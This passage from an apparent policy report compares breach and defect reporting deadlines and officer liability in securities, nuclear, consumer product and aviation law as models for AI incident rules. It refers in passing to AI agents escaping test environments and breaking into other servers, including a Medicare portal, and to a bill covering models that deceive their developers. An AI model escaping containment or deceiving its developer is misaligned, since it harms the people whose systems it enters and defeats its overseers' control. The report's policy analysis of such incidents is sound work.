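| The SEC's claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement misled investors | Could continue | The alleged facts, if true, would support a fraud claim |
| Other statements before the attack exaggerated the company's security | Dismissed | They were too vague for investors to rely on |
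| SolarWinds' filings of December 2020 played down the attack | Dismissed | They were not misleading |
| Weak security was a failure of internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law on those controls covers financial accounting |
| SolarWinds had poor procedures for deciding what to disclose | Dismissed | It had such procedures, and a few misjudged incidents did not make them defective |

The claim about accounting controls was the most ambitious. Securities law requires public companies to control access to their assets, and the SEC argued that this included software and databases. If the judge had agreed, the SEC could have pursued almost any public company with weak security, even one that had never lied about it.

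The surviving claims put Brown at risk of liability. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge found that the SEC had adequately alleged Brown's state of mind and could pursue him for disseminating and promoting the statement. But the ruling came before any trial and addressed only what the SEC had alleged.

The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot sue over the same conduct again. It said only that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did "not necessarily reflect" its position on other cases, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal agreement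 does not address what changed after July. The SEC had new leadership by then, which may partly explain the dismissal.

### Concealment and weak security

Courts held Sullivan liable for hiding a breach, both at trial and on appeal. They have not accepted that poor company defences alone make a security chief liable under securities law, but the judge in Brown's case was willing to treat lying about security as possible fraud.

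The FTC went further in a settlement with the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The order, finalized in January 2023, requires Rellas for ten years to make sure that any company he runs has a security programme if it holds data on more than 25,000 people. He accepted the order without a trial, so no court had to decide whether poor security alone justified it. The order also applied to a chief executive, who controlled the budget.

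This suggests that an officer at an AI developer who skips a safety test faces less risk under existing American law than one who falsely tells the public that the test took place. A new statute could change that by making the officer responsible for taking reasonable steps, as British banking law does. Concealment is easier to punish fairly, because an officer who lacks the money or authority to fix a problem can still avoid that liability by telling the truth.

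### Notification deadlines compared

Breach notification rules mostly require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, but under the proposed AI rules, if an AI agent broke into another company's server, the agent's developer would have to report it.

| Rule | What starts the period | First report due | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, unless people are unlikely to be at risk | Further details in phases | National data protection authority |
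| EU network security directive (NIS2) | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours after becoming aware, then a final report a month after that second report | National cyber response team or regulator |
| SEC rule for public companies | Deciding that an incident is material | 4 business days | Amended filing if information was missing | Investors, through a public filing |
| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours | Updates as the facts change | Department of Financial Services |
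| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Supplements as needed | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

Most of these first reports are due sooner than those under the EU's AI Code of Practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The critical-infrastructure rule shows how long it can take to put a reporting deadline into practice. Congress passed the underlying law, CIRCIA, in 2022, and CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that the definition of a reportable incident was so broad that it would flood CISA with minor cases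 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

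CIRCIA also gives companies that report a safe harbour. Regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely from a company's report to CISA, and nobody can sue a company for having submitted one. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report. NIS2 offers less protection. Notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, but authorities can still act on what they learn.

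In New York, a financial company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a certification by 15 April each year that the company materially complied with the state's cybersecurity rule during the previous year. If it didn't, they must instead sign an acknowledgement that identifies the failures and sets out when the company will fix them. The acknowledgement is in effect a yearly violation report to the regulator, and it makes reporting more honest than it would be if the regulator accepted only declarations of full compliance.

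In 2021 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the lender Residential Mortgage Services $1.5 million. The company had not reported a breach of an employee's email account, yet had certified that it complied with the rule. The department has brought several such cases against companies, but does not appear to have fined an officer for signing a false certificate.

NIS2 puts responsibility mainly on top management rather than the security chief, which avoids punishing a security chief for the board's refusal to fund security. Top managers must approve and oversee the company's security measures, and EU countries must make it possible to hold them liable for infringements. If a company that NIS2 classes as essential ignores orders to fix its security, authorities can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive.

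### Why staged reports suit unclear incidents

In the first hours after a break-in, a company may know that someone got into its systems but not what they took, how they got in or whether they have left. A law that requires a complete report in 72 hours therefore encourages companies to guess.

NIS2 requires more detail at each reporting stage. The early warning mainly covers whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The second report gives an initial assessment of the incident's severity, along with any technical traces that could help others detect the same attacker. The final report explains the likely cause and what the company did about it.

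Suppose a similar rule applied to AI developers and the engineer's email of Friday 5 March made the company aware of the break-in. The early warning would be due at 9 a.m. on Saturday and the fuller report at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March. If the company filed the fuller report exactly at that deadline, its final report would be due on 8 April. The safety officer could send Saturday's early warning without knowing whether the agent had copied any files.

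In the Medicare case, an early warning would have been due by 13 August 2026, four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. A mandatory second report would also have given the company a deadline to recheck whether the agent had accessed credentials, which OpenAI apparently got wrong in the email.

Companies worry that regulators will later hold mistakes in an early report against them. The SolarWinds ruling is somewhat reassuring because the judge considered how early in the investigation the company made its first public filing, which came within two days of learning of the attack. But a reporting law should state that companies may correct honest mistakes without penalty, rather than leave this to a judge.

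### How a materiality test delays the deadline

Under the SEC's rule, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. CNA reports that the filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances. A company that is still estimating that effect can say it has not decided whether the incident is material, so its four days to file have not started.

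Suppose the company that the agent broke into is listed in the United States and discovers the intrusion on Friday 19 March. Its lawyers and accountants conclude on Monday 29 March that the incident is material. A filing by Friday 2 April, two weeks after the discovery, is on time. If they had taken until 12 April to decide, the deadline would have been 16 April.

The SEC tried to limit this by requiring companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". When it adopted the rule in 2023, it gave a board committee deliberately postponing the meeting where it would have to decide as an example of such delay. The requirement rules out obvious stalling, but it is hard to prove that a company took too long over a difficult judgement.

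Materiality also measures harm to investors. A breach at a very large company could expose a government database and still have almost no effect on the share price. If a law on AI incidents used this test, a small developer might have to report a break-in that a large one could keep quiet about.

Some evidence suggests that companies with worse breaches are more likely to keep them quiet when they have discretion. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a disclosed attack was discovered, and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld one was. The study predates the SEC's deadline and could only include hidden attacks that eventually came out. Still, it suggests that companies would rather not classify as material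 the incidents that a regulator most wants to hear about.

### Insurance for officers

Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to cover legal costs, settlements and damages when someone sues their senior people. Policies usually stop covering officers once a court has found, in a final ruling, that they committed fraud or another crime, and often exclude government fines. The insurance is therefore more useful to someone like Brown, who had to defend himself for two years, than to someone like Sullivan after his conviction.

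Directors' and officers' insurance does not always cover security chiefs. Policies often cover only people whom the board has formally appointed as officers, and a security chief may be several levels below the board. In 2024 the American insurer Crum & Forster introduced a separate policy for security chiefs. An AI safety officer whose title is just "designated member of staff" should probably check the wording of the company's policy before accepting the job.

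Proofpoint's *Voice of the CISO* (2024) surveyed 1,600 security chiefs in 16 countries. Of these, 66% said they were concerned about personal liability, and 72% said they would not join an organisation that did not offer them directors' and officers' insurance or something similar, up from 61% a year earlier. Proofpoint sells security software and paid for the survey, but these answers don't obviously help its sales. If AI developers' safety officers feel the same, a law that exposes them to lawsuits should at least let their employers pay for their defence, as Britain's rules for senior bankers do.

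### Resignations and pressure to stay silent

The evidence that personal liability drives security chiefs out of the job comes mostly from surveys. In a 2024 survey for BlackFog, a security company, about a quarter of security leaders in the US and Britain were considering leaving their jobs, and nearly all of those mentioned stress or the demands of the job. In a later BlackFog survey, 70% of respondents said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the role. Neither survey shows that anyone resigned because of liability, and long hours may be a bigger reason.

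Pressure to stay silent about breaches seems to be common. Bitdefender, which sells antivirus software, asked IT and security staff whether they had ever been told to keep a breach confidential when they knew they should report it. In 2023, 42% said yes, and 30% said they had kept one quiet. In 2025, 58% said they had been told to keep quiet. The two surveys used different samples, so the increase may not be real. Both took place after Sullivan's conviction, so the conviction evidently did not end the practice.

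Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2025) gives a lower figure, with 21% of security chiefs saying they had felt pressure from executives or directors not to report a compliance issue. Splunk asked about compliance issues, whereas Bitdefender asked about breaches. Splunk's respondents were also more senior, so some of them may have been applying the pressure themselves. About 59% told Splunk they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored compliance requirements, but they might not follow through.

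Personal liability may help an officer whose chief executive is pressing them not to report a breach. "I could go to prison for this" is a better answer than "I think we should report it". But liability helps only if the officer fears prosecution more than losing the job, so protection from dismissal also matters.

### Whether short deadlines make reports worse

No study appears to have compared the quality of reports under short and long deadlines, but regulators' experience gives some idea. The GDPR's 72-hour limit took effect in May 2018. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection authority, said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In about a third of them, callers decided after talking to his staff that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. He complained that some companies reported every incident as a precaution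 and that some reports were incomplete.

American companies reacted similarly to the SEC's rule, which took effect in December 2023. Several of the first filings under the new heading for material incidents described breaches that the company had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to report such breaches under a different heading so investors could distinguish them from material ones. This looks like defensive reporting, though it was much easier to fix than the excess of suspicious activity reports from banks.

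The problem in both cases may have been unfamiliar rules and a vague threshold more than the short deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The higher threshold would probably reduce trivial reports more than the extra day would. But a similar change for AI would also remove reports of near misses, even though the same kind of failure could later let an agent reach someone else's server.

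## Reporting of defects in nuclear supply, consumer products and aviation

People who work in nuclear supply, consumer products and aviation have to report some dangers before anyone is hurt, which most AI incident laws do not require. The American government can punish executives in nuclear supply and consumer products who knowingly fail to report. Aviation law relies more on protecting pilots and air traffic controllers who report dangers.

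### Nuclear suppliers under Part 21

Nuclear plant operators buy valves, pumps and control equipment from many other companies, and may not discover a faulty part until an emergency. In 1974 Congress made senior people at those companies responsible for reporting such faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies that law through Part 21 of its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977). The duty falls on directors and on any "responsible officer", meaning the president, a vice-president or someone else with executive authority over the work, so a junior compliance manager would not qualify.

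The officer must report a defect in a safety component if it could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. The officer must also report a failure to comply with nuclear law if it relates to such a hazard. Part 21 therefore sets a deadline for violation reports, unlike the AI statutes. It excludes violations that have little to do with safety, which avoids many trivial reports.

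Suppose a supplier has sold valves to a plant, and one of its engineers finds that they contain the wrong steel. The engineer finishes a note about it on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's note documents the wrong steel, which counts as "discovery" | | Monday 1 March |
| The supplier evaluates whether the steel could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days from discovery | Friday 30 April |
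| The supplier informs a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation | Friday 7 May |
| The officer gives the NRC a first notice | 2 days after receiving the information | Sunday 9 May |
| The officer sends a written report | 30 days after receiving the information | Sunday 6 June |

The NRC could thus wait 69 days for a notice under a rule that appears to require one within two days. The supplier is supposed to evaluate the fault and inform the officer as soon as practicable, so a company that finishes its evaluation in a week cannot hold the result until May. If it needs more than 60 days, it must send the NRC an interim report by 30 April describing the problem and giving a date for finishing the evaluation.

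OpenAI might have met these limits when it told Australia about the Medicare breach. If its record of 12 August 2026 counted as discovery, it would have had until 11 October just to complete the evaluation, and it emailed on 10 September. The Australian government could have argued that the evaluation was already over by 12 August, because OpenAI had documented the breach by then.

In the invented AI case, the engineer emailed the safety officer directly on 5 March, before any evaluation. Under Part 21, an officer must notify the NRC after obtaining information "reasonably indicating" a defect. A regulator applying the same rule to AI could argue that the two-day deadline expired on Sunday 7 March. The officer would answer that the two days begin only once the company has identified a defect, and the wording gives some support to both readings.

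The written report must give the date the officer obtained the information, so the NRC can check whether the notice was late. California does not ask AI developers for the equivalent date. The report must also state how many of the faulty parts are in use, where they are, and what the supplier is telling its customers. A supplier that cannot evaluate a fault itself has five working days to warn its customers so they can evaluate it.

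Makers of ordinary commercial parts are exempt from the duty to report defects. A company that tests such a part and accepts it for safety use takes on that duty. A similar rule for AI could exempt the maker of off-the-shelf software. A developer that relied on the software to contain an agent would then have to report the software's defects.

### What happens to a silent nuclear officer

An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, which, adjusted for inflation, can exceed $300,000 for each day the violation continues. A wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The officer can have someone else send the notice but remains responsible for it. An officer who assumes that a colleague has reported the defect must still notify the NRC, unless the officer actually knows that it has received written notice.

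Companies that hold or are applying for a nuclear licence can be fined without proof that anyone knew about the defect. But the clause on company fines does not list suppliers without a licence, so at those firms the officer is the more obvious one to penalise. Under the American AI statutes, by contrast, only the developer is liable for penalties.

Part 21 requires a company to inform one of its officers once it has finished evaluating a defect. This makes it harder for officers to avoid finding out about the defect, and it gives investigators a record of when an officer was told.

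The reporting system is weakest before a warning reaches the officer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Part 21 was already in force in February 1978, when Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo warning colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. He proposed new instructions for operators, but the proposal stalled inside the company. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island, which used a reactor from the same supplier, made much the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

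Part 21 may change soon. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 21 among the parts that planned rules would amend. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight to remove outdated requirements, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). It is unclear whether the officers' duty will survive unchanged, but the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors include the same two-day notice (eCFR). They also let companies send the notice by email, whereas fax is still the preferred method under Part 21.

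### The 24-hour rule for consumer products

Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company that makes, imports or sells a product must report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product is dangerously defective. The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours.

As in nuclear supply, the company first gets time to investigate, normally up to ten working days. If a similar rule applied in the invented AI case, the investigation would have to end by 9 a.m. on Friday 19 March. The report would be due at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March, because weekends do not count. The engineers confirmed the break-in only at that time, so the company would have had to report on suspicion or be late.

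The duty extends to individual directors, officers and agents, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. A knowing and wilful failure to report is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison. The Act also allows civil fines for "knowing" violations, and for these fines it treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable person would have found out with due care. An executive who carelessly overlooked a defect could therefore be fined for not reporting it, but not imprisoned.

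### The Gree executives

The first trial for failing to report a product defect under the US Consumer Product Safety Act took place in 2023. Prosecutors tried Charley Loh, chief executive of Gree USA, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, who had sold dehumidifiers that could catch fire. Both men were part-owners of Gree USA, which imported the machines from the Chinese manufacturer Gree.

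| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2012 | Gree USA's chief executive saw a video of a burning dehumidifier and emailed it to a manager at Gree's Hong Kong company, marked "urgent" |
| August 2012 | A test of the plastic followed |
| September 2012 | By now Chu and Loh had received multiple reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire |
| The next six months or more | They told the CPSC nothing about the defects and kept selling |
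| 2013 | The companies recalled the dehumidifiers |
| March 2016 | Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million for reporting late |
| March 2019 | A grand jury indicted Chu and Loh |
| November 2023 | A jury in Los Angeles convicted them |
| June 2025 | A judge sent Chu to prison for 38 months and Loh for 40 |

Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure* (2025) traces the case from the 2012 video to the sentences. According to the evidence at trial, Chu and Loh knew they had to report at once. According to Feldman's *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives* (2023), they had also sold the machines with marks that falsely certified compliance with safety standards. The recall notices link more than 450 fires to Gree dehumidifiers, although the recalls included machines that Chu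 and Loh had not sold.

The jury convicted each man on one count of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and one of failing to report, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Found Guilty in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution*. It acquitted both of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported. Executives could therefore face prison for failing to report even without a wire fraud conviction.

Judge Dale Fischer rejected the prosecutors' request for up to ten years in prison and the defence's request for probation. She found that the men had known "beyond doubt" that the machines could burst into flames and had put their own finances above consumers' safety, Courthouse News reported. Chu was also fined $5,000 and Loh $12,000. Three Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million to resolve their own criminal cases.

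In *USA vs. Charley Loh* (2025), the court ordered Loh to surrender to prison by 15 September 2025. Both men had appealed their convictions and sentences to the Ninth Circuit by July 2025, according to Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025).

The Gree case shows that prosecutors can prove executives knowingly failed to report a defect when they have the executives' emails and test results. It is weaker evidence that the threat of prison makes executives report promptly. Congress created the reporting duty in 1972, half a century before the first convictions of executives, so an executive in 2012 had little reason to expect prosecution. The company's civil penalty, which Arnold & Porter's *Benchmark Product Safety Case* (2025) describes as a record at the time, came much sooner than the prison sentences.

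Unlike a typical safety officer, Chu and Loh also owned part of the business and profited from every machine they sold. The safety officer in the hypothetical AI case had one email and no obvious financial motive. Under a similar AI law, that officer would be more likely to face a civil fine than prison.

### Officers liable without knowledge in food and drugs

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, courts can convict an executive of a crime if the executive had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive knew anything was wrong.

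The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on the company's guilt. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the public could not protect itself from bad drugs, so Congress could put the risk on people who had a responsible share in selling them.

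John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park about them. When he asked his staff, they told him that a vice-president was dealing with the problem. A later inspection found that conditions had improved but that rodents were still contaminating food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. His fine was only $250, but the ruling meant that an executive could not escape liability by delegating the work to someone who then failed to do it.

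The court allowed a defence for executives who were "powerless" to prevent the violation. If an AI law adopted the doctrine, a safety officer who lacked the power to stop a release could use that defence, but the chief executive who overruled them could not. This partly addresses the objection that safety officers would be blamed for decisions they did not control, and does so better than a law that attaches liability to a job title.

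The responsible corporate officer doctrine has led to prison sentences as well as fines. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter helped run it. In 2010 salmonella in the company's eggs made thousands of people ill. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible officers, and in 2015 a judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They argued that the prison sentences were unconstitutional because the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. A federal appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one in 2016. It pointed out that the DeCosters knew or should have known about the risks at their farms, so the ruling does not settle whether a court could imprison an officer who had been careful.

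This kind of liability gives executives a strong reason to prevent violations, but not to report them. Suppose an AI law made any officer who could have prevented the 1 March break-in criminally liable for it. The safety officer would already be guilty when the engineer's email arrived four days later, and prosecutors could use a report to the regulator as evidence. Lawmakers who want reports would have to add a separate penalty for not reporting, a benefit for reporting, or both.

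### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation regulators want to hear about mistakes that nearly caused an accident, and often only the pilot or air traffic controller who made the mistake can tell them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other aviation staff to report certain events that endangered an aircraft or could have if left uncorrected. Staff must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their employer then has 72 hours from learning of it to tell the authorities.

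If a similar rule applied to AI, the engineer in the invented case could have waited until 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March to report internally. Because the engineer wrote on 5 March, the company's report to the regulator would have been due on 8 March. Even if the engineer had used all 72 hours, the regulator would have had a report by 11 March.

The European rule also allows time to investigate, but only after the first report. If there is a safety risk, the employer generally has 30 days to send its preliminary analysis and three months to send the final one. Nuclear suppliers and importers do most of their investigating before they report, so their reports can come later even though their nominal deadlines are shorter.

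A European authority that learns of an inadvertent violation only from a report must normally not take the person to court or penalize them. Employers must also not punish staff for what they report. National criminal law still applies, so the regulation does not guarantee immunity from prosecution.

Reporting to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes identifying details from the reports. If a pilot unintentionally enters restricted airspace and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still formally find a violation. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years and the event was not an accident or a crime. A pilot who misses the deadline loses the waiver, but reporting late is not itself illegal.

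Rosenkrans (2012) writes in *Voluntary Revelations* that American air traffic controllers reported far more once they had their own programme. Officials, who had an interest in promoting the programme, also found the reports more candid and detailed than before. Candour matters because a frightened controller can comply with a reporting duty by writing as little as possible.

### The Danish experiment

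Denmark provides the best-known evidence that protection increases reporting. In 1997 its aviation authority had to release the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

In 2001, the Danish parliament unanimously amended the Air Navigation Act to create a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system, which took effect that August. Staff who reported an incident within 72 hours received immunity, and anyone who breached confidentiality committed an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an account by the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, calls this last provision unusual.

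Danish controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. Reporting was still clearly better after two years, according to a paper for a conference of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

Reports in Denmark rose 60-fold because controllers reported a larger share of their near misses, not because flying had become 60 times more dangerous. If controllers have 1,000 near misses every year but report 15 one year and 900 the next, the statistics will seem to show a disaster, although only the authorities' knowledge has changed. A state that publishes annual counts of AI incidents would face the same difficulty, because a developer that reports many incidents may just be more honest than one that reports none.

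Reports of runway incursions in Europe, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, rose from 550 in 2004 to 611 in 2005. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, thought better reporting explained the increase, and high-risk incursions were becoming less common, according to Learmount on the news site FlightGlobal. Serious events are harder to hide than minor ones, so their number is a better guide to whether danger has increased. Eurocontrol's figures on automatic collision warnings from the same period also suggest that reporting was uneven. About half of the participating countries reported these warnings at a tenth of the highest country's rate or less, and differences in safety probably don't explain the whole gap.

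Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report at the same time, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of immunity. The starting figure of 15 was also so low that almost any serious effort could have multiplied it. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence on confidentiality, since disclosure was the main thing that changed.

Prosecution seems to have had a similar effect in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to Moxon, also on FlightGlobal. The head of the Dutch air traffic control company said it was still suffering from the effects. He had an interest in protecting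 his staff, but this fall and the Danish one were both large and followed a loss of protection.

These figures show that people who fear exposure or prosecution keep quiet, even when the law requires them to report. They don't show that more reports led to fewer accidents. Bankers who fear penalties, by contrast, seem to report too much. A likely reason is that a suspicious activity report describes a customer's conduct, while a controller's report may describe the controller's own mistake.

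An AI safety officer is somewhere between the two, reporting on an employer and perhaps on their own team. Confidentiality would also be harder to provide than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name, a report could describe any of thousands of flights. But there are only a few frontier developers, so the details of an agent's escape might identify the company even if the report doesn't name it.

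### What remains punishable in aviation

| | EU | Denmark's 2001 system | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a report? | Yes, for listed events | Yes | No |
| Time limit for the individual | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days to qualify for the waiver |
| Protection | No penalty for most inadvertent violations, subject to criminal law | Immunity and confidentiality | No fine or licence suspension |
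| What the protection leaves out | Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk | Accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by alcohol or drugs | Deliberate violations, accidents and crimes |

The European exception for serious disregard of an obvious risk is narrow. According to *European Union Regulations*, it requires a "profound failure of professional responsibility" that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety. A tired controller who confuses two flight numbers would almost certainly keep the protection, while one who repeatedly ignores a collision alarm would probably lose it.

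Regulators can also act on evidence from other sources, such as radar data and a passenger's complaint, even if the pilot has reported the same violation. The protection mainly prevents people from being worse off for reporting truthfully.

In a system like Denmark's, the engineer who wrote the email of 5 March would keep their immunity even if their own mistake had let the agent out. The safety officer who did not pass the email on would have no immunity, because they never reported anything.

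## Proposals made for AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Most American proposals of 2025 and 2026 include either a reporting deadline or personal liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, includes both, but the deadline applies to the company, and individuals face prison only for defying a government order. None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

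### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. It would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reporting duty has no revenue threshold, so it would apply to a start-up with no revenue.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill. They must have introduced it on 23 July, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*. The printed text is dated 22 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives June, but the law firm was probably thinking of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released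 on 4 June and later split into 11 bills.

The bill lists the same four types of critical safety incident as California's law: stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. But California counts stolen weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has no such condition, so it could cover break-ins like those of 2026.

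Much would depend on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. A developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off. If the phrase includes an agent escaping from its test environment, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach by 23 July, the day the bill was introduced and three days after OpenAI identified the agents as its own.

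The 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, as in Illinois, so the report in the invented case would probably be due on Monday 8 March. If someone's life is at risk, the developer must also tell the police within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

A developer that misses the deadline can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day it is late counts as another violation. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so under this bill its report would have been due on 15 August. If it had told Commerce only when it emailed Australia, it would have been 26 days late and could have been fined up to about $26 million. But the bill does not require the developer or Commerce to warn the victim, so the Medicare portal might have stayed just as exposed even if OpenAI had reported on time.

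The report can contain as little information as a Californian one. Commerce can ask for more, and should ask when the developer discovered the incident.

The bill contains no safe harbour and no protection for employees. The engineer could use the confidential reporting channel, since it is open to the public, but would need another law for protection against retaliation by the developer. The bill would also override state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State whistleblower protections might survive because they are not among the three subjects the bill would override.

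### Prison for defying an emergency order

FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows about the order and helps them break it also face a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, for which the text does not require wilfulness.

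Suppose the Secretary serves an order on the invented developer on 23 March 2027, and the chief executive tells staff to keep the agent running. The chief executive could go to prison. An engineer who knew about the order and obeyed the chief executive could be fined and might also be prosecuted. A safety officer who objected would not be liable, which addresses the complaint that such laws punish people who lack the power to decide.

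The safety officer who held back the email of 5 March would also not be liable, because there was no order to violate yet. The Secretary cannot issue an order about a danger that nobody has reported, so this part of the bill does little to speed up a first report.

The bill would require any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside verification organization. If the organization determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. It could also choose to refer breaches of the verification rules to the Attorney General. A senior person at the organization would have to certify that each assessment report is accurate and complete.

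The bill requires less of individuals who work for the developer. Each large developer must register three contacts, the first of whom receives the government's inquiries. An auditor must also assess each year whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its safety framework. The bill sets no penalties for the contacts or the senior people.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be eligible for a vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require reports of more incidents and would override only less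 strict state laws.

### Moran's seven days

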